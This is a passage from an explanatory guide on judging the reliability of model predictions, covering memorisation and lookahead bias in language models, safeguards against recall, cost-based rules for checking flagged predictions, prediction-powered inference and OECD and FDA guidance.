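4. **Measure agreement.** Scattered poses are a strong warning. Close agreement is encouraging, provided that the poses form one group instead of two. She should compare ipTM only with values from the same model.
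5. **Alter the pocket.** She can replace the amino acids around the ligand with bulky ones and predict again. If neither the pose nor the confidence changes, the model is not responding to the pocket's chemistry. The original pose may still be right, but she shouldn't use the model to predict the effect of a mutation or a small change to the ligand.
6. **Compare with a different kind of method.** In the Mac1 study, the errors of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 had a correlation of 0.72, while those of AlphaFold 3 and the docking program had a correlation of 0.45. Agreement with docking is therefore better support than agreement with a second co-folding model. Docking into the protein shape that the co-folding model predicted is a weaker check, since an error in that shape affects both.
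7. **Try known cases.** If structures of the same protein with other ligands appeared after the training cutoff, she can run the model on them and see how often poses with similar agreement were correct.
8. **Test the pose in the laboratory.** She can mutate an amino acid that the ligand appears to touch and measure whether binding weakens. A weaker signal supports the pose but doesn't prove it, because a mutation can also affect binding from a distance. Before she commits months of synthesis to the pose, a crystal structure is the safer basis.

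## When a language model predicts results it may have read

Language models learn from research papers, news reports and official statistics, so when someone asks one to predict a past result, its training data may already include that result. Suppose the chemist wants to know whether a language model can forecast experiments. She describes a study from 2019, asks how it turned out, and gets the right answer. If the training data included the paper, she may have tested only what the model had memorised.

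A model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data end. Economists call it lookahead bias when a forecast uses information from after the date it is supposed to have been made. Keeping later facts out of the input does not prevent this, because the model's parameters already contain them. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may rate a housing article from 2007 as gloomier than a reader would have at the time.

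### Recall of economic data

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They asked it for the value of a named quantity on a given date. The table compares dates from 1990 up to the cutoff with dates from then to February 2025.

| Quantity | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
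| US economic growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 with the previous two days' values supplied, average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| S&P 500 with the previous two days' values supplied, direction of change correct | 80.8% | 54.4% |

When the prompt includes the previous two days' values, the average error hardly changes at the cutoff. The index moves little from day to day, so a model can get a small error by repeating yesterday's value, even if it doesn't remember the right one. The direction of the change is a better test, and on that test the model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

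Recall was better for well-known companies. For share prices in the ten years before the cutoff, the average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. The model's stated confidence was only weakly related to the size of its errors, with a correlation for the S&P 500 of −0.14 before the cutoff and −0.10 after it. Abstention was slightly more useful, since GPT-4o declined to answer for 62 of 354 trading days after the cutoff and for none of the 8,488 before it.

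### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Some researchers instruct the model to use only what people knew at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones, so the instruction evidently didn't stop it from using later information.

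Repeating the instruction in the user's message changed the result. The model then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 9 of the other 13 right. It appears to have obeyed, though Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that outputs alone cannot confirm this. A correct answer could come from forecasting skill or from memory, and a wrong one could come from an inability to forecast or from imitating a forecaster in 2010.

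Masking, which removes names, dates and numbers from a text, has a similar weakness, because a model may work out the company from context and then remember what happened to it. From masked transcripts of calls in which managers present results to investors, GPT-4o identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and small companies 31% of the time. It need not have memorised the transcripts to do this. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, it named the company in 21% of cases when the headlines came from before its training cutoff, and in 29% when they came from after it.

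A company is much harder to identify from a single headline. For the largest companies, the model named the right one 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. But always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so the model may have beaten random guessing mostly by naming famous companies.

### Models trained only on older text

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. This resembles counterfactual memorisation, except that they leave out all later text instead of one example. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a chatbot trained on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades of later events for testing. The paper suggests comparing it with ordinary models of similar size to estimate lookahead bias. The comparison is rough because the ordinary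 models may also be better at understanding language.

*DatedGPT* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison, using twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each. All were trained on about 100 billion tokens, with cutoffs one year apart from 2013 to 2024. Tests of how well each model predicted text from different years confirmed that its knowledge stopped at its cutoff. When the models predicted share returns from news headlines, those whose training data covered the outcome period had a statistically significant advantage.

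The size of the bias depends on the task. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used a date-limited model to predict the next day's share returns from news. Its risk-adjusted returns were comparable to those from leading models without a date limit, so the researchers describe lookahead bias in this application as modest. One share's return on one day is an obscure fact, so a model is less likely to have memorised it than a national unemployment rate.

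Existing date-limited models are small, so their forecasts show little about what a leading model could have predicted without later knowledge. Date-limited models also depend on their training text being correctly dated, and a web page dated 2012 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2016.

### Choosing the real neuroscience abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that language models can predict research findings. Its benchmark, BrainBench, contains 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, each paired with a version in which an expert changed the result, for example from "increases" to "decreases". The 15 models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the 171 human experts and 50% expected from guessing.

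Luo and colleagues took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than having the model answer in words. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of a version's token probabilities. If that mean is 0.50 for the first version and 0.48 for the second, the perplexities are 2.00 and 2.08. The model's choice is then the first version, and the difference of 0.08 is used as the measure of its confidence.

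Luo and colleagues report that this confidence is well calibrated. They sorted the test cases into 20 bins by confidence and found that accuracy rose from the least to the most confident bin. This is evidence of discrimination, meaning that confidence helps separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, but it is not evidence of calibration, because a difference in perplexity is not a probability.

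To check for memorisation, they compared each text's perplexity with how far zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, could shrink it:

ratio = zlib entropy / perplexity

If zlib compresses a text poorly but the model predicts it easily, the ratio of the text's compressed size to its perplexity is high, which suggests that the model was trained on it. The Gettysburg Address, which appears on many websites, showed signs of memorisation, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

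This check is too weak to rule out memorisation. For models with known training data, the ratios for articles in that data overlapped heavily with the ratios for articles outside it. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store scientific articles as general patterns. Because of this overlap, the ratio also can't reliably detect an article the model has read once, a problem it shares with other membership inference methods. But a faint trace of the article might be enough to pass the test. If both versions would otherwise have a perplexity of 2.08, lowering the real version's perplexity by 0.01 makes the model choose correctly but changes the ratio by only half a percent.

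Two other checks tested for memorisation. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before the models' training ended. More convincingly, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench articles. It also outperformed the experts, which recall of the test abstracts can't explain.

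It is less clear that the task measures forecasting. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the background sentences may hint at it. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the changed result. They were therefore using the rest of the abstract, but this doesn't show whether they relied on the methods or the hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so success doesn't require reading an abstract as a person would.

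Cases that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others (average correlation 0.75), but the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. Agreement from a second model therefore supports a prediction much less than agreement from an expert. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* builds on this by combining human and model judgements, and Luo and colleagues report that the combination outperforms either alone. Both follow-up studies use BrainBench, so neither replicates the original result on new findings.

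### Predicting survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups that read different texts, then compare the groups' answers. The treatment effect is the difference between the average answers. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people in each group and calculated the predicted effects from those answers.

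The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. To test whether GPT-4 was recalling results, the researchers separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted before its training cutoff, and the correlation remained high.

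This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just reciting results, although it may have read about similar experiments. Learning from those is generalisation, but the success may then not extend to a new kind of experiment. By contrast, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. A model could have read about any of those, so the 78% alone doesn't show how many results it predicted rather than remembered.

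A high correlation can also hide large errors. If the real effects are 1, 3 and 5 points and the predictions are 2, 6 and 10, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the real effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. This is a minor problem when choosing which of several messages to test first, but a serious one when deciding how many people to recruit for a study. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who expects twice the real effect would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

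Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason for the lower correlations is that the interventions in a megastudy usually share a goal, so predicting which topics produce large effects helps less.

### Solved and unsolved problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" ones (quoted in Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). The Decoder reports that the model had only found published results that Bloom did not know about.

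A colleague's earlier post had been more accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised the model's literature search and put "solved" in quotation marks, because someone had solved the problem 20 years earlier. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it isn't evidence that a model can produce a new one. The episode also shows that "open" on such a list may mean only that the people who keep it don't know of a solution.

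If a problem really is open, there is no published proof for a model to recall. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, the model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Because the list is fixed, the score reflects failures as well as successes, whereas company announcements usually mention only successes.

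Models have also solved much more famous problems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. A computer can calculate one, the determinant, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The conjecture was that no such method exists for the other, the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions.

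The models can't have recalled these proofs from the literature. An obscure Erdős problem may have a forgotten solution in an old journal, but specialists had worked on VP ≠ VNP for decades and would almost certainly have noticed a published proof. Only the proof counts as evidence here, because a model asked just whether VP equals VNP could have answered "no" by repeating the published conjecture.

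The proofs may still reuse known techniques. Aaronson writes that both appear to compress the problem in a highly non-trivial way and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs something that differs from every item on a list. For example, given a list of infinite sequences of digits, one can make a new sequence by changing the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second and so on. The new sequence is not on the list, because it differs from each entry in at least one digit.

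A model could have learned this method from thousands of textbooks, as mathematicians do. Applying it to a new problem counts as generalisation, even if the model memorised some of the steps. Solving an open problem doesn't show how far the new proof is from the closest published one, because Lean accepts both a proof that adapts a known argument with one small change and a proof that needs a new idea.

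An open problem also stops being a test of this kind once someone publishes a solution, because later models may have read it and models with web access can look it up.

### What each safeguard leaves unproved

Testing on later data is the most widely available safeguard. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict the scores that newly posted papers reported for AI systems, before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5's average error on 79 results was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average. In the paper's other tests, predictions with higher confidence generally had smaller errors, so confidence was useful for deciding which predictions to keep.

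The safeguard depends on knowing the model's training cutoff. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats results from 2024 onwards as later data for Qwen3 models, but says that their exact cutoff is not available. There is also little later data at first. Over 17 months, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time in the long run could easily score from about 48% to 92%, so a short test may not distinguish skill from guessing.

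Another test that works on old data is to change the facts in the prompt. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* asked four models to estimate how willing people in different countries thought their compatriots were to act on climate change. The prompt included people's actual willingness in each country. When the researchers reversed that figure, so that high became low, every model's error rose, which shows that all four used the information in the prompt. GPT's average error rose from 13.2 to 18.5 percentage points, but Claude's rose only from 5.4 to 6.2. Claude's estimates also kept some of their correlation with the real values, so it may have relied partly on what it had learned about each country in training.

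| Safeguard | What it rules out | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Later data | Recall of the outcome, if the stated cutoff is right and the model cannot search the web | Skill on cases unlike earlier ones, or any skill at all if the sample is small |
| Unpublished data | Recall of a published result | That similar published studies did not give the outcome away |
| Date-limited models | Recall of anything after the date, if the texts are correctly dated | What a larger model could have predicted without later knowledge |
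| Altered facts | Answers that ignore the prompt and come only from memory | That memory plays no part when the facts are unaltered |
| Open problems | Recall of a complete published solution, if none exists | How original the solution is, and how often the model would succeed on other problems |

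## Deciding what to do with a flagged prediction

Suppose the chemist can check a predicted melting point by measuring it, at a cost of 1, and acting on a wrong prediction costs her 20 in wasted work. If the prediction has a chance p of being right, acting on it unchecked has an expected cost of 20(1 − p). She should skip the check only when

20(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.95

If a check costs C and an error costs L, checking a prediction is worthwhile only when its probability of being correct is below 1 − C/L. For example, if a check costs 1 and an error costs 4, the user can accept any prediction with a probability above 75% without checking it.

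The rule depends on good calibration. If predictions labelled 95% are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss per accepted prediction is 20 × 0.2 = 4, not 1. Measuring every compound would have cost 1 each, so she would have been better off without the confidence numbers.

A user can test the label by checking a random sample of the predictions that carry it against measurements. If all 59 predictions in a sample are right, the user can be 95% confident that more than 95% of all predictions with that label are right. If the sample has only 20 predictions and all are right, the same confidence level gives a lower limit of about 86%.

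### Choosing between the available actions

| Action | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The chance of error is below the threshold | Poor calibration |
| Abstain | Other candidates are plentiful | The dropped cases differ from the rest |
| Run an experiment | Errors are expensive and a measurement is possible | The measurement can also be wrong |
| Run a simulation | It costs much less than an experiment | It misses some errors |
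| Ask a person | The person knows something the model does not | The person defers to the model |
| Collect training data | Many future predictions will be of the same kind | The uncertainty is noise that more data cannot reduce |

A cheap check can be worth adding even if it misses some errors. Suppose a simulation costs 0.5 and catches 80% of errors. Its expected total cost is 0.5 + 4(1 − p), because a fifth of the errors still get through. The chemist should then accept predictions above about 97%, simulate those between 87.5% and 97%, and measure the rest.

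If she abstains, she also loses the value of the compound she gives up. With hundreds of similar candidates, dropping one might mean a loss of only 0.4, which is less than that of either check, so she should accept predictions above 98% and drop the others. If the compound is her only candidate, she should measure it.

A person may be more useful than another model for a second opinion on a flagged prediction, because models often do badly on the same cases, as they did on BrainBench.

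### Measuring where the model is unsure

A measurement can also improve later predictions if the chemist adds it to the training data. Choosing new training cases by the model's uncertainty is called active learning. In *Less is more*, Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018) tested it on neural networks that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. Each training example required a quantum-mechanical calculation, which takes far longer than a prediction.

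In one study, researchers trained an ensemble of networks and ran it on many candidate molecules. When the networks disagreed strongly about a molecule, the researchers simulated it, added the result to the training data and retrained. The resulting model outperformed an earlier one trained on randomly sampled data, using 10% as much data. Some of this reduction may come from the new data covering a wider range of molecules, and it was a reduction in simulations rather than laboratory experiments.

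Active learning has two drawbacks if the chemist also wants reliability flags. It never selects cases where all the networks make the same error. The cases it does select are unusually hard, so she needs a separate random sample for testing and for calibrating conformal intervals.

### When the model has recalled the answer

A memorisation flag doesn't give a probability of error, so the cost threshold doesn't apply to it. A recalled melting point may be usable, but the chemist should find the source, check that it gives the same value and cite it instead of the model. If she can't find the source, she should treat the value as unverified. If the model agrees with a handbook it was trained on, the two count as one piece of evidence, because the model may only be repeating the handbook.

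An answer the model has recalled is not a discovery, even if it is new to the person who asked. A literature search therefore has to come before any claim of discovery, as OpenAI's mistaken announcement about the Erdős problems shows.

Recalled answers also don't belong in an estimate of accuracy on new cases, so the chemist should leave out any test compounds that appear in the training table. She should find them by searching the table, not by a memorisation flag. A flag based on how easily the model predicts an answer would also remove compounds that are new but easy, making the estimate too low.

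### How people respond to confidence displays

A well-calibrated confidence score helps only if the person who sees it makes better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants used a model's predictions to guess whether people in census data had high incomes. Showing the model's confidence helped participants judge when to trust it but did not make their decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that they knew little that the model didn't, so they could seldom correct its doubtful predictions.

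The wording of a flag also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a first-person hedge, such as the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and were right more often. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal hedge, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

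People also ignore warnings that appear too often. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. People can ignore reliability flags for the same reason, although the alerts in these studies were not confidence scores from a machine learning model and many of the overrides were justified.

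Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and a flag catches 40 of them but also marks 190 correct ones. Only 17% of the flagged predictions are wrong, so a user may soon stop reading the warnings. With the chemist's costs, that would be a mistake, because accepting a flagged prediction unchecked has an expected loss of about 3.5, while checking it costs 1. Accepting all 1,000 predictions unchecked would cost 1,000, as would checking them all. Checking only the flagged ones would cost 430, made up of 230 for the checks and 200 for the ten errors the flag missed. Showing users these figures might help them see why a warning is worth acting on even though most warnings are false.

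### How keeping only confident predictions biases a result

Researchers often discard low-confidence predictions and analyse the rest. This can give a wrong result even if every remaining prediction is right.

Suppose the chemist wants to know what share of 1,000 compounds melt above 200 °C. Of these, 800 belong to familiar families, where the share is 10%, and 200 to unfamiliar ones, where it is 40%, so the overall share is 16%. She keeps only the predictions the model is confident about, which cover 760 familiar compounds and 40 unfamiliar ones. If the shares among these are still 10% and 40%, she will find 92 high-melting compounds among 800, or 11.5%. A risk–coverage curve would not show this gap, because it only counts errors among the predictions she kept.

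She can use confidence to decide how to sample instead of what to discard. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a method that sorts outputs into groups by confidence, checks a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size. Suppose 9,000 predictions have high confidence and 1,000 have low confidence, and she checks 50 of each. If 48 and 30 are right, the estimated accuracy is

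0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 60% = 92.4%

Simply pooling the 100 checks would give 78%. The estimate is valid even if the confidence numbers are badly calibrated, because it relies on random sampling within each group. Better confidence numbers only make the estimate more precise.

Checking only the flagged cases leaves the errors among the unflagged cases unknown, and those errors are hard to measure because they are rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model labels job postings for a trait that 13% of them have, and misses 55% of the postings that have it. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. That is fewer than two on average for each of the ten subgroups in the analysis, too few to correct the result for any subgroup.

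Some errors also matter more than others. In biodiversity data from Kenya, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports a diversity score of 8.16 from the submitted species labels and 4.94 after experts had checked them. The score depends on the number of species and how evenly they occur, so adding a false rare species can change it more than confusing two common ones. The paper's method therefore sends experts the records whose correction would be most informative about the final score. Its intervals remain valid whenever the experts stop checking, but ordinary intervals can be misleading if checking stops as soon as the result looks good.

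### Correcting a result with a small checked sample

Treating predictions as measurements carries the model's errors into the result, while using only real measurements wastes the information in the predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For an average, their estimate is

average prediction for all the unmeasured cases − average of (prediction − true value) in the checked sample

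Suppose the model predicts an average melting point of 140 °C for 10,000 compounds. The chemist measures 100 other compounds, drawn at random from the same source, and finds that the model's predictions for them are 6 degrees too high on average. The corrected estimate is 134 °C. Its 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(σ_error² / n + σ_pred² / N)

where σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors in the n checked cases, and σ_pred is that of the predictions for the N unmeasured ones. If these are 15 and 48 degrees, the interval is 134 ± 3.1 °C.

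| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Predictions treated as measurements | 140 ± 0.9 °C |
| Prediction-powered inference | 134 ± 3.1 °C |
| The 100 measurements alone, if they also average 134 °C | 134 ± 9.8 °C |

The first interval is the narrowest but does not account for the model's bias. The third is based on an assumed standard deviation of 50 °C for melting points. The chemist would need about 1,000 compounds to reach ±3.1 °C by measurement alone.

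The correction doesn't depend on how the model works, but the basic version requires the checked cases to come from the same population as the rest. If the chemist measures only compounds with confident predictions, she will probably underestimate the error. The model also must not have been trained on the checked compounds. If it had memorised their melting points, its errors on them would be close to zero and the correction would not remove the bias.

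Poor predictions can make the interval wider than the one from measurements alone. In the example, an error spread of 60 degrees would give an interval of ±11.8 °C. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a number λ chosen from the data. At λ = 0 the predictions have no effect, and at λ = 1 the method is the same as the original version. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis, 2025) reports still narrower intervals on data from ecology, astronomy and censuses.

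These methods correct a summary statistic, such as an average, but not the individual predictions. The chemist would have a much better estimate of the average melting point of the 10,000 compounds, but still wouldn't know which predictions were wrong.

### What regulators and journals ask for

Chemical regulators have the oldest rules. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed in 2004 on five principles for models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. One is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability. The others are that it should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, appropriate measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

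A valid model can still make unacceptable predictions, so OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added four principles for individual predictions. The input must be correct, the substance must be within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, regulators should normally not consider the prediction further. They may make an exception when, for example, nobody can do the experiment but they still need a number.

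The framework doesn't prescribe how to define the domain. Developers can usually improve a model's measured performance by narrowing the domain, so a reader needs to know both the accuracy and how many substances are excluded. The framework also warns about models that check molecules for harmful fragments. If such a model finds none, the substance may be safe, or it may contain a harmful fragment that the model never learned to detect.

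The OECD published the current version, the second edition, in 2024. It adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions. The framework is guidance, and each authority decides how much uncertainty it will accept.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a broader process for AI models whose results support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) has seven steps:

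1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

The risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequences are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a manufacturer uses a model to check how full drug vials are, but also measures a sample from each batch. The consequences are still high but the influence is low, so the risk is medium.

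The draft asks companies to explain how they estimated the uncertainty of predictions and kept the test data independent of the training data. If a person makes the decision with the model's help, the company should test the two together. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously, add data or safeguards, change the model, or abandon that use.

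The guidance does not cover drug discovery, so it would not apply to the chemist's search for a molecule. It is also not binding, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) still listed it as a draft in October 2026. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reported in July that the pace of the agency's AI plans was uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer had left. The agency has also published ten guiding principles developed with the European Medicines Agency and dated January 2026 in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

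*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers agreed on for research papers in any field that uses machine learning. Authors who follow it justify the claim that their study is free of the main kinds of leakage, report uncertainty in enough detail for readers to judge it, and state where their claims stop applying.

The checklist is voluntary unless a journal requires it. Some journals require or endorse other checklists, and all JMIR journals, which publish health research, have adopted *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*. Use can still be very low. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies that use language models to summarise medical text, cites a review in which 211 of 216 publications did not mention any reporting standard.

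### What a paper should report about its flags

- What the flag is meant to detect, such as errors, unfamiliar inputs or recalled answers, and what counts as a correct prediction.
- How the authors computed it, with the model version, the threshold and the data they used to choose that threshold.
- How they separated test cases from training data, and what overlap remains.
- Calibration and discrimination on the test cases, with the number of predictions and errors, confidence intervals and separate results for important subgroups.
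- How a simpler signal performed on the same cases.
- How many predictions the flag rejected, what happened to them, and the error rates among accepted and rejected predictions in a random check.
- Accuracy on new cases, separate from answers the model may have recalled.
- The costs of errors and checks that the threshold assumes.
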